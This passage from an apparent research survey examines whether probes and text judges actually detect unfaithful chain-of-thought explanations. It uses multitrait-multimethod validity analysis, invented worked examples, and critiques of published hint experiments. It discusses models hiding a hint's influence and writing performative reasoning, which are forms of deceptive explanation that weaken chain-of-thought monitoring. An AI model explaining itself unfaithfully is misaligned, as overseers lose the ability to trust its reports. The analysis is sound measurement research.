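Now suppose one probe is meant to detect unfaithfulness and another low confidence. The two traits are unrelated (ρ = 0), but both probes load 0.5 on a shared method factor, perhaps because both respond to the format of the prompt. Their scores will correlate 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A researcher might conclude that models explain themselves less faithfully when they are unsure, although the whole correlation comes from the prompt format. Two measures of the *same* trait that use unrelated methods and each load 0.5 on the trait would also correlate 0.25, so a researcher cannot tell from the correlation alone whether two measures share a trait or a method.

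Method variance also makes a score look reliable. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that would recur if someone measured the same thing again in the same way, and in this model it equals a² + b². A probe with a = 0.3 and b = 0.8 would have a reliability of 0.73, even though unfaithfulness accounted for only 9% of the variance in its scores.

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. By this standard, a probe's held-out AUROC resembles a reliability coefficient, because the same procedure produced both the training labels and the held-out labels. The probe can learn that procedure's quirks along with whatever the procedure measures, even though the two methods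 look quite different, with the probe reading activations and the labels coming from comparing answers and checking text.

### The matrix and its four criteria

To separate traits from methods, Campbell and Fiske measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Three traits and two methods give six measures and 15 correlations. Three of these compare the same trait across methods and form the validity diagonal. Six compare different traits measured by the same method and form two heterotrait-monomethod triangles, one for each method. The other six compare different traits measured by different methods and form two heterotrait-heteromethod triangles, one on each side of the validity diagonal.

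The measures' reliabilities go on the table's main diagonal. One method's reliabilities and the triangle next to them make up a monomethod block. The validity diagonal and the two triangles beside it make up a heteromethod block.

Campbell and Fiske read the matrix by four criteria:

1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
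2. That correlation should be higher than the correlation of either measure with a different trait measured by the other method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation of either measure with a different trait measured by its own method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods one uses, so that the most closely related pair within one method is also the most closely related pair within the other method and across methods.

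Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the rest is evidence of discriminant validity.

Few of the published measures that Campbell and Fiske examined met all of these seemingly undemanding criteria. When schoolchildren rated their classmates, their ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, activity-wheel measures of rats' hunger and thirst correlated 0.87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on a retest.

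A single block can therefore be misleading. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes toward fathers correlated 0.64 with attitudes toward bosses, which looks like evidence for a general attitude to authority. But the interview and checklist measures of attitudes toward bosses correlated −0.10 with each other, so the two methods did not agree even about bosses.

Even the best data Campbell and Fiske found had exceptions. In ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated 0.46 for assertiveness and 0.43 for talkativeness. But self-rated assertiveness correlated 0.48 with teammate-rated talkativeness, slightly higher than either same-trait correlation.

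Campbell and Fiske say that failing the comparison with other traits measured by the same method is probably typical in research on individual differences, so that failure alone is not a reason to judge a probe harshly. A worse sign is a probe that agrees less with another method's measure of the same trait than with that method's measure of a different trait, because a shared method can't explain the higher agreement.

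*Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the matrix to ratings of summaries written by language models, treating each rater as a method and qualities such as coherence and relevance as traits. If one rater's scores for coherence and relevance correlate as strongly as two raters' scores for coherence do, the scores may mostly reflect the rater's habits. In the paper's case study, human ratings did not separate the qualities cleanly.

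### Correcting for unreliability

Noise pulls correlations toward zero. A low correlation between a probe and another measure could therefore mean that they detect different things, or only that one of them is noisy. If their reliabilities are r_xx and r_yy, and the errors are random and unrelated, the correlation they would have without noise is:

corrected r = r / √(r_xx·r_yy)

If a probe and a text reader correlate at 0.35 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.35 / √0.48, or about 0.51. Xiao and colleagues point out that the denominator, about 0.69, is also the highest correlation the two measures can have at the population level, even if they measure exactly the same thing.

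The correction removes random error but leaves method variance in place, because it recurs from one measurement to the next. The correction also depends heavily on the estimated reliabilities. If both were 0.3, the corrected correlation would be 1.17, an impossible value that would mean the estimates or the assumptions were wrong. Researchers should therefore report the original correlation beside the corrected one. Marsh et al. (2026) extend Campbell and Fiske's framework with latent correlations, which estimate how the underlying traits are related after a statistical model accounts for measurement error.

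### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers use two methods to measure three traits in the same set of explanations: unfaithfulness (U), low confidence (C) and length (L). In method P, they train a separate probe for each trait. In method J, a reader who sees only the text judges each trait. The matrix below leaves out the reliabilities of the confidence and length measures.

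| | U by P | C by P | L by P | U by J | C by J | L by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U by P | (0.80) | | | | | |
| C by P | 0.62 | | | | | |
| L by P | 0.40 | 0.25 | | | | |
| U by J | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | (0.60) | | |
| C by J | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.50 | | |
| L by J | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | |

The two measures of unfaithfulness correlate at 0.35. With a few hundred explanations, a correlation of that size would be clearly above zero, so the probe meets the first criterion. A paper that reported only this number could fairly call it moderate agreement between two very different methods.

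The unfaithfulness probe fails the second criterion. Its scores correlate 0.45 with the reader's judgements of low confidence, but only 0.35 with the reader's judgements of unfaithfulness. The reader's judgements of unfaithfulness also correlate more strongly with the confidence probe (0.40) than with the unfaithfulness probe. The unfaithfulness probe fails the third criterion too, because it correlates 0.62 with the confidence probe and 0.40 with the length probe, both above 0.35.

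The other two traits do much better:

| Criterion | Unfaithfulness | Low confidence | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across methods | Met (0.35) | Met (0.60) | Met (0.80) |
| Higher than other traits by the other method | Failed (0.45 and 0.40) | Met (highest is 0.45) | Met (highest is 0.30) |
| Higher than other traits by the same method | Failed (highest is 0.62) | Narrowly failed (0.62) | Met (highest is 0.40) |

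So the methods can agree about a trait, and the problem is specific to unfaithfulness.

This matrix meets the fourth criterion, that the traits show the same pattern of correlations within and across methods. Unfaithfulness and low confidence are the most closely related pair within each method and in both triangles across methods. This shows only that the two are related however one measures them. The traits themselves might be related, or both measures of unfaithfulness might be responding to confidence.

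Noise doesn't explain the failures. Correcting for unreliability raises the 0.35 correlation to about 0.51, but it raises the other correlations too. The 0.62 correlation would rise to 0.62 / √0.8, or about 0.69, even if the confidence probe were perfectly reliable. The corrected correlation between the reader's confidence judgements and the unfaithfulness probe would fall below 0.51 only if the judgements had a reliability above 0.99.

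The two probes' shared method explains some of their 0.62 correlation. The corresponding correlations across methods are 0.45 and 0.40, so if the two methods measure the traits about equally well, the shared method adds roughly 0.2. Two probes that each loaded about 0.44 on a common method factor would show an increase of this size. The shared method does not explain the correlations across methods.

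To convert these correlations to AUROCs, suppose the reader gives yes-or-no verdicts, half of them yes, and the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two verdicts. The correlation of 0.35 with unfaithfulness then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70, and the correlation of 0.45 with low confidence corresponds to about 0.76. The researchers could truthfully report that their probe detects unfaithfulness with an AUROC of 0.70, even though the same scores detect low confidence better.

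This still doesn't prove that the probe measures confidence. When two methods agree poorly about a trait, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering whether both methods are inadequate, whether only one is, or whether the trait isn't a single thing. A reader who sees only the text is a weak judge of unfaithfulness, so some of the disagreement may come from the reader's errors. The researchers should next replace the reader with a better second method and find explanations that are confident but faithful, or unfaithful but not confident.

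### From a high AUROC to a claim about unfaithfulness

In practice, most researchers start with much less than a matrix. They have a probe and a high AUROC on held-out cases, and they want to conclude that the probe detects unfaithfulness. That conclusion needs four more premises:

1. The labels record unfaithfulness.
2. No rival property explains the score.
3. The score survives a change of method.
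4. Variation in unfaithfulness is what moves the score.

A probe can have a high AUROC without detecting unfaithfulness in general. The labels may record reasoning errors instead of unfaithfulness. If every unfaithful case also has a wrong answer, as happens by design in some hint tests, the probe could be detecting wrong answers. It might also learn something specific to hints in metadata and fail when the hint is a professor's opinion.

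The premise that a measure differs from rival traits is always provisional, because researchers can test it only against the traits they have measured. By contrast, Campbell and Fiske consider agreement between two clearly distinct methods a satisfactory minimum for convergence. For unfaithfulness probes, the rival traits measured should at least include wrong answers, low confidence, topic, length and prompt wording, because all are easy to measure and likely to differ between labelled groups.

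Even that comparison can mislead if researchers restrict one trait's range more than another's. Suppose they match faithful and unfaithful explanations for length but not for confidence. Length can then explain little of the probe's score in this dataset, so the probe will look largely independent of length, even though it might respond to length wherever length varies.

A narrow enough use requires none of this. Like someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, a developer who wants to catch unverbalised flips on one kind of question with one kind of hint needs only a good AUROC on representative cases. The premises become necessary when the developer calls the property unfaithfulness and uses the probe where nobody planted a hint.

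When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl point out that the fault could lie in the test, in the theory around the construct or in the experiment. Suppose a probe trained on omitted hints fails to detect chains of thought that had no effect on the answer. Its developers could reply that these chains aren't unfaithful in the sense they meant. That may be a reasonable refinement, but Cronbach and Meehl would require them to test the narrower claim on fresh data, because otherwise they could explain away any failure by redefining unfaithfulness.

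### Is validity a matter of causes?

The premise that unfaithfulness changes the score comes from a different view of validity. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They conclude that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score rather than how it relates to other attributes.

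The trait-method model shows why this is a serious objection to relying on the matrix. Suppose unfaithfulness and low confidence correlate 0.9 in a dataset. Suppose also that a probe's scores and a text reader's judgements of unfaithfulness each load 0.6 on unfaithfulness and otherwise contain only random noise. The two will correlate 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the reader's judgements of low confidence load 0.9 on low confidence, the probe will correlate 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.49 with them. Because 0.49 is higher than 0.36, the probe fails the second criterion, much as in the worked example, although unfaithfulness is the only trait that affects its score.

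A bad probe can also pass. If the probe and the reader both respond to the difficulty of the question, their scores will agree with each other and may correlate only weakly with confidence or length. The matrix will appear to support the probe's validity unless it includes difficulty as a trait.

The usual reply is that correlations are evidence for the causal claim even though they don't constitute validity. If unfaithfulness affects both a probe's scores and a reader's judgements, the scores and judgements should tend to agree. If only confidence affects the probe, its scores should follow confidence more closely than unfaithfulness. The example with a correlation of 0.9 is a reason to collect cases where one trait is present without the other, which would make the matrix informative again.

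The older view also drew on evidence beyond passive correlations. Cronbach and Meehl recommended trying to change the construct experimentally and checking whether the score changes too. Messick thinks that such experiments, and direct study of the processes behind test responses, are probably more informative than correlations between tests. The causal definition adds to the older view by stating what all this evidence is supposed to establish.

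It also makes validity depend on whether the attribute exists. If unfaithfulness is several separate failures, there may be no single attribute called unfaithfulness that could affect a score.

The definition also affects probes that read activations before the chain of thought begins, because the unfaithfulness of an explanation the model has not yet written can't have caused those activations. Such a probe might still predict unfaithfulness very well by detecting something that later leads to it, such as the influence of the hint. It might also measure a disposition to explain unfaithfully, if the model already has one before it starts writing. Showing that it measures such a disposition would take experiments on what produces the signal, which is a separate question from whether the model later uses it.

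## What the published probes are trained to predict

A probe's labels can fail to record unfaithfulness because researchers label something easier to check. Some studies label whether a hint changed the answer. Others label whether the text mentions the hint, or only which option the model will choose.

### Answers that move with a hint

In hint experiments released in March 2026, Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B). They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering general knowledge (MMLU), science (ARC-Challenge), algebra (AQuA) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). A 2025 workshop paper, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, trained similar probes on one model and MMLU alone.

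For each question, Mirtaheri and Belkin ran the model once without a hint and then once per answer option with a hint favouring that option. They did this with three kinds of hint. A sycophancy hint attributes the answer to an expert. A consistency hint adds an earlier turn in which the model appears to have given the answer, followed by a request to explain its reasoning. A metadata hint puts the answer in an XML tag.

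Suppose the model answers A without a hint. If the hint favours A and the model answers A again, the case is "aligned". If the hint favours B, the case is "motivated" when the model switches to B and "resistant" when it stays with A. Switches to an option the hint didn't favour were uncommon. Consistency hints changed the most answers and metadata hints the fewest.

These labels record whether the answer moved with the hint, regardless of what the explanation says. The only check on whether the explanation mentions the hint is a filter that drops any chain of thought containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". On a sample, the filter caught nearly all the mentions that GPT-5-nano found. But Mirtaheri and Belkin don't apply it to consistency hints, which produced the highest share of motivated cases, so a chain of thought containing "I already answered B" would still count as motivated.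 The prompt also asks the model to explain an answer it has apparently given, so the user arguably wanted a one-sided defence of B.

Some of the aligned cases, which serve as negative examples, are likely to be unfaithful. A model that copies hints it disagrees with may also copy hints that match the answer it would have given anyway. Its answer doesn't change, so the case counts as aligned, even if the chain presents the copied answer as the result of careful reasoning. If a hint is strong enough to change most of the answers it disagrees with, it probably also influences some of the answers it agrees with.

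### The probe and its scores

The main probe is a Recursive Feature Machine, which scores a new activation by its similarity to the training examples:

similarity(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / L)

Here x and x′ are two activations, L controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M controls how much each direction in activation space counts towards that distance. The procedure fits a predictor with these similarities and measures how steeply its output changes in each direction. It then rebuilds M to give the steep directions more weight, and repeats the cycle ten times.

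Unlike a linear probe, this non-linear probe can compute whether the option the hint favours matches the one the model would otherwise choose, provided the activations encode both options. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that the model itself represents the mismatch, since the probe may have computed it. The non-linear probe's advantage over the linear one was clearest on activations from before the chain of thought.

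Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes for two tasks. In the first, the probe is trained on the activation just before the chain of thought begins to distinguish motivated cases from all others, aligned and resistant. It reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82. The second task includes only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, so the probe is trained to distinguish motivated cases from aligned ones.

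On this second task they compared the probe with GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the chain, the answer and a description of the hint, then scored how likely it was that the model would have answered differently without the hint. A probe reading activations from before the chain did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the whole chain. A probe reading activations from the end of the chain did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama.

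Besides having access to activations, the probe had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled cases with the same kind of question and hint, whereas GPT-5-nano had only instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labels would show how much of the probe's margin came from the activations.

### Detection before the explanation exists

Twenty chains of thought sampled from one hinted prompt share the same activation just before the first word, so a probe that reads that activation gives them all the same score, even if five acknowledge the hint and the rest don't. Zaman and Srivastava's repeated sampling suggests that chains from the same prompt do differ in this way, at least when the hint is a professor's opinion.

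One reply is that the probe detects an early commitment to an answer, which later makes the explanation unfaithful. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model may settle on the hinted option as soon as it has read the prompt and then write a justification for it. This is plausible, since Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they start reasoning. A probe for such a commitment could be useful, because a developer could stop a suspect run before the model generates its reasoning.

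A commitment to the hinted option doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. A model could commit to B because an expert recommended it and then write "I'm relying on the expert here". The keyword filter removes most chains like this from the sycophancy and metadata datasets, so a probe that detected only the commitment would score as if it detected unfaithfulness.

Researchers could separate the two by keeping the motivated cases that acknowledge the hint and comparing their scores with those of the cases that don't. If the scores are about the same, the probe measures the hint's influence on the answer. If acknowledged cases score lower, the reply becomes stronger, because the activation would then carry information about how the model will explain itself.

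Mirtaheri and Belkin's hint-recovery experiment gives some indirect evidence about commitment. They trained a separate probe to identify the hinted option at different points in the chain. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy at one middle layer was 0.99 at the start, fell towards chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. They interpret this as the model re-engaging with the hint as it approaches its answer. The pattern doesn't look like a commitment that stays equally readable throughout, although the model can always look back at the hint in the prompt. At the end of the chain, the hinted option was also recoverable when the model had rejected it, so recovering the option is not evidence that the model committed to it.

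### What the correctness of the hint gives away

Every option gets a hint, so some hints are right and most are wrong, and that difference alone can separate motivated cases from aligned ones. The following example uses assumed numbers, not results from the study, to reason about the design.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly without a hint. Each option gets one hint, which makes 400 hinted prompts:

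| | Hint is right | Hint is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint agrees with the unhinted answer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Hint disagrees with the unhinted answer | 20 | 280 | 300 |

If the model keeps its answer whenever the hint agrees with it, the top row contains all the aligned cases, and the hint is right in 80% of them. The motivated cases come from the bottom row. If the model's tendency to switch is unrelated to whether the hint is right, the hint is right in about 7% of these cases (20/300).

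A classifier whose only input is whether the hint is right, and which labels a case as motivated if the hint is wrong, reaches an AUROC of about 0.87 without any information about the explanation. Given a random motivated case and a random aligned case, it ranks them correctly if the motivated case has a wrong hint and the aligned case has a right one, which happens 0.933 × 0.8 = 74.7% of the time. The two cases tie 24% of the time, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.747 + 0.12, or about 0.87.

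For a model with accuracy a on questions with k options, the same reasoning gives:

AUROC = 1/2 + [a − (1 − a)/(k − 1)] / 2

The AUROC depends most on the model's unhinted accuracy. It falls to 0.67 at 50% accuracy and to 0.5 at 25%, the accuracy of guessing. The assumed 80% is realistic for MMLU. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports unhinted accuracies of 70% to 81% for three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, which would give AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87.

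The assumption about switching is less realistic, but it affects the figure less. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones, and a model probably accepts a correct hint more readily. If it were three times as likely to switch to a correct hint as to a misleading one, the figure would still be 0.81.

The 0.87 is only for separating motivated cases from aligned ones, so it isn't comparable to the reported range of 0.65 to 0.82, which comes from a task that also includes resistant cases. Resistant cases, like motivated ones, mostly have wrong hints, so knowing whether the hint is right is less useful on that task. That knowledge alone would give an AUROC of about 0.65 if the model followed half of the hints it disagreed with, and about 0.73 if it followed 80% of them. It therefore doesn't explain the higher scores in the reported range.

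A probe might not need any information about the correct answer. When every case ends with the hinted answer, "motivated" means that the hint disagreed with the model's unhinted answer, so a probe that detected this disagreement perfectly would have an AUROC of 1.0. This is closer to what Mirtaheri and Belkin want, because a hint must have influenced the model if the model switched to the hinted answer. But the probe would have detected only the disagreement. The hint's influence is guaranteed by the researchers' choice to include only cases that end with the hinted answer. Resistant cases, where the hint disagrees with the model's unhinted answer and the model doesn't adopt it, provide a simple check. If the probe also gives these cases high scores, it is detecting disagreement.

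Using only hints that point to wrong options, as Hong and colleagues do, removes the correctness shortcut but creates another. Every aligned case then comes from a question that the model gets wrong unaided, while 240 of the 280 hints that differ from the model's unaided answer are on questions it gets right unaided. Under the same assumptions, a probe that detected only whether the model could answer the question unaided would have an AUROC of about 0.93.

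A better control is to compare aligned and motivated cases using only wrong hints and questions that the model gets wrong without a hint. The hint, the unhinted answer and the final answer are then wrong in both groups. At 80% accuracy, Mirtaheri and Belkin's 800-question MMLU test set would give about 160 aligned cases and up to 320 motivated ones for each kind of hint. That is enough for a useful AUROC, which they could calculate from the responses they already have.

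### Separating influence from acknowledgement

Hong and colleagues train their probe to predict only whether the hint influenced the model. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. They count a case as unfaithful when the probe's prediction and Qwen3-32B's judgment differ.

Their influence label uses the probability of the hinted option:

Δp = p(hinted option, with hint) − p(hinted option, without hint)

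A case is positive if Δp is above 0.1. This label can register an influence too weak to change the answer, which Mirtaheri and Belkin's labels can't. When the probe detected influence, Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged the hint 28.6% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 23.1%. Across this task and two others without hints, the probe's held-out accuracy was 0.83 to 0.91.

The judge is the weak point because its instructions count any reference to the hint as acknowledgement, even one that rejects it. If a model writes that the user's suggestion of C is wrong, and the probe correctly detects no influence, the case counts as unfaithful even though the explanation is accurate. For Qwen3-8B, 9.0% of all cases combined acknowledgement with no detected influence, and some of these may be honest rejections.

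The paper is inconsistent about which token the probe reads. The main text places the probe at the end of the hint, before any reasoning, while the appendix places it at the answer letter. This matters because a probe at the answer letter could do well by detecting whether the answer matches the hint. Since every hint is wrong, a match is already strong evidence that the hint influenced the answer.

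In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) train a probe to predict whether the chain of thought mentions the hint, regardless of whether the hint had any effect. Its AUROC across four kinds of hint ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 on MMLU and from 0.61 to 0.70 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures are somewhat too high because the group picked the best layer using the test data.

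On GPQA, the three models chose the hinted option only 41% to 71% of the time. In many of the other cases, the model probably ignored the hint and had nothing to report, but its chain of thought still counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that acknowledging a hint doesn't establish faithfulness in the usual sense. A simple text search for mentions of the professor could also detect acknowledgement without a probe.

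In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-14B 200 pieces of code to check for security flaws, then fed its own reasoning back to it and recorded the activations. Their probes predicted whether the reasoning contained certain steps, such as tracing how data flows through the program, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The probes also had no greater advantage over the text classifiers on the model's own reasoning than on analyses written by a different model. If the probes had detected the computation behind the reasoning, one would expect a greater advantage on the model's own reasoning.

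### Unfaithful spans

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti et al., 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, looks for unfaithfulness in parts of a chain of thought. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* describes this target as unfaithful spans that a hint induces. Occhipinti and colleagues find that faithfulness is "to some extent" encoded as linear directions in the middle-to-late layers of reasoning models. As evidence, they report that probes can detect it and that adding such directions to the activations changes the model's explanations.

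Nguyen and colleagues' main results are for steering, which recovered monitorability in up to 46% of cases, with collateral effects below 5%. They count recovery only among chains that were unfaithful to begin with, and their collateral effects include chains that steering made worse. The 46% therefore doesn't measure a probe's accuracy or the net improvement across all chains. If half of the chains were unfaithful at the start, a 46% recovery rate would fix 23% of all chains, before subtracting any that got worse.

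Labelling spans makes sense when a particular sentence misdescribes what the model did. It works less well for omissions, because a hint the model never mentions isn't in any span. In resampling experiments, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues found that a hint's influence usually builds up gradually over the chain of thought, so a labeller who had to mark the unfaithful part could reasonably mark all of it or none of it.

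Occhipinti and colleagues also find that steering works about as well when they build the directions from synthetic chains instead of the model's own. Synthetic chains are much easier to collect, but the result raises a doubt about what the directions represent. A chain that someone else wrote to look unfaithful didn't come from the model's own reasoning, so there is no mismatch between the two for a direction to capture. A direction learned from such examples must come from how the text reads. Steering along it may still affect how the model explains itself, but a probe along it could be detecting the style or content of unfaithful text.

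### Decoding the answer early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a probe to predict which option the model will finally choose, using activations from only the first part of the chain of thought. They don't label explanations. They look for "performative" reasoning, in which the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

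*Reasoning Theater* studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on MMLU and a hard subset of GPQA. Its probe combines activations from many tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports in its summary that the best probe reached 87.98% accuracy on MMLU, averaged over all positions in the chain of thought. Linear probes that read a single token reached at most 31.85%, compared with 25% for guessing.

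The researchers compared this probe with two other ways to find the answer early. In one, they cut off the chain and made the model answer at once. In the other, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same partial chain and identify which option the model had settled on, or answer "N/A" if it couldn't tell. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers did much better than Gemini early in the chain. On GPQA, all three started low and improved gradually.

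The researchers compared how fast each method's accuracy rose as the chain went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe and Gemini was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the two benchmarks was much smaller, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. The researchers conclude that reasoning is more performative on easy questions.

The label here is only the final answer, so any evidence of unfaithfulness must come from the gap between the probe's performance and that of the reader, Gemini. Easy questions can produce this gap without much unfaithfulness, because a capable model that saw only the question could predict most of DeepSeek-R1's answers when both models are usually right. The researchers gave Gemini an "N/A" option to discourage it from working out the answer itself, so part of the gap may come from answers Gemini could have worked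 out but was discouraged from giving. A probe that starts near its maximum accuracy also has little room to improve, which increases the difference in slopes.

One of their examples shows that an early prediction is not always a commitment. On a question about Python, the probe was 90% confident in option B after the model had gone through the choices. At step 38, the model's reasoning identified a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and the model changed its answer to C. If the model had given B as its final answer, the earlier confidence might have looked like a settled belief. Even when the answer doesn't change, a model that goes on to check a likely answer isn't necessarily misrepresenting anything.

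The model's response to a question about the term "New World Order" is a better example of performative reasoning. The probe was more than 90% confident from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Here a specific statement seems to conflict with the activations. Boppana and colleagues also found that remarks such as "wait" were about half as common per step in chains where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 against 0.045), which suggests that these remarks often reflect real uncertainty. To label explanations as unfaithful, researchers would need to compare individual statements with the probe in this way, because the final answer alone doesn't show whether the text is accurate.

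### What each label leaves out

Mirtaheri and Belkin come closest to labelling unfaithfulness itself when they use sycophancy and metadata hints. The label covers whether the hint influenced the answer, and the filter covers whether the explanation omitted it. Hong and colleagues also cover both influence and omission, but they make the comparison outside the probe.

| Probe | What the label records | What it leaves out |
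|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and Belkin, before the chain | Whether the answer will switch to the hinted option | What the explanation will say |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin, after the chain | Whether a hint that the model followed disagreed with its unhinted answer | Copying of hints that the model already agreed with; acknowledgement of consistency hints |
| Hong and colleagues | Whether the hint raised the hinted option's probability by more than 0.1 | Acknowledgement, which a separate judge scores |
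| Nguyen and colleagues | Whether the chain mentions the hint | Whether the hint affected the answer |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the chain contains a particular reasoning step | Whether the step is correct or contributed to the answer |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Unfaithful spans that a hint induces | Omissions and gradual influence, which have no clear location |
| Boppana and colleagues | Which option the model finally chooses | Whether the explanation describes how the model chose it |

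## Whether different measures of unfaithfulness agree

A probe can average out random errors in its labels, but it will learn systematic ones. If two reasonable ways of labelling the same explanations disagree systematically, probes trained on them will detect different things, even if each probe scores well on held-out data labelled the same way as its training data. The probes can therefore have convergent validity only if the labels do.

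### Three ways to label the same answers

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three classifiers to label the chains of thought for the 10,276 hint-influenced answers that 12 models gave in *Lie to Me*. The first searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second runs the same search and passes whatever it misses to three language models, which vote. The third uses Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, which is a stricter test than whether the text mentions the hint.

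The pattern search gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, the pipeline 82.6% and the Sonnet judge 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 91.6%, 94.8% and 74.8%. Comparing the pipeline with the Sonnet judge is more informative than comparing it with the pattern search, because the pipeline keeps every match the search finds and so is not independent of it. The 74.4% is also doubtful, since Young's breakdown by type of hint averages about 82%.

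Two classifiers that both label most explanations faithful will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the classifiers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at its usual rate. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

For example, grader hints put the answer in what looks like grading code. On the 2,829 chains with these hints, the pipeline and the Sonnet judge agreed that 1,968 were faithful and 318 unfaithful, so observed agreement is p_o = 0.808. The pipeline labelled 80.6% of chains faithful and the judge 77.7%, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.806 × 0.777 + 0.194 × 0.223 = 0.670. Kappa is therefore 0.138 / 0.330, or 0.42.

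The table gives results for every type of hint. Its last column, calculated from Young's counts, shows the highest kappa the two classifiers could have reached given how often each labels chains faithful.

| Hint | Faithful by pipeline | Faithful by Sonnet | Agreement | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
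| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 0.28 | 0.65 |

The two classifiers' labels for sycophancy are related, despite a kappa of 0.06. The pipeline labelled 56 of the 2,034 chains unfaithful, and Sonnet agreed about 54 of them but labelled another 883 unfaithful as well. The pipeline may well be applying a stricter standard than Sonnet to the same property.

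The results for consistency hints are more worrying, because kappa is far below the highest value it could have reached. The pipeline gave the label "unfaithful" to 36% of the chains that Sonnet labelled unfaithful, but also to 23% of those that Sonnet labelled faithful, so a difference in strictness can't explain the disagreement.

Young describes a common pattern in the sycophancy cases: the model mentions that the professor suggested B, then writes that careful analysis also led it to B. The pattern search counts this as faithful and Sonnet doesn't. Young finds both readings defensible. But the model had switched to the hinted option in all of these cases, so the claim of independent analysis probably misdescribes what happened, and Sonnet's label seems closer to the usual definition of faithfulness. Sonnet is not always stricter, though. In one metadata case it accepted the phrase "expected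 format" as an implicit reference to the hint, which seems lenient.

Young has no human labels, so the comparison can show that the classifiers differ but not which of them is right.

A probe's measured accuracy depends heavily on which classifier supplies the labels. A probe that perfectly reproduced the pipeline's sycophancy labels would find 54 of the 937 chains that Sonnet labels unfaithful, and its AUROC against Sonnet's labels would be 0.53. A probe that perfectly reproduced Sonnet's labels would have an AUROC of 0.76 against the pipeline's.

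Model rankings also depend on the measure. Qwen3.5-27B ranks as the most faithful of the 12 models by the pipeline but seventh by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The rank correlation is 0.67, but with only 12 models its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

### Tests of different kinds

Young's classifiers are all applied to the same text to detect signs of the same hint. Less similar methods can agree even less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measure faithfulness with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features. They identify the features active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought, then remove them and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

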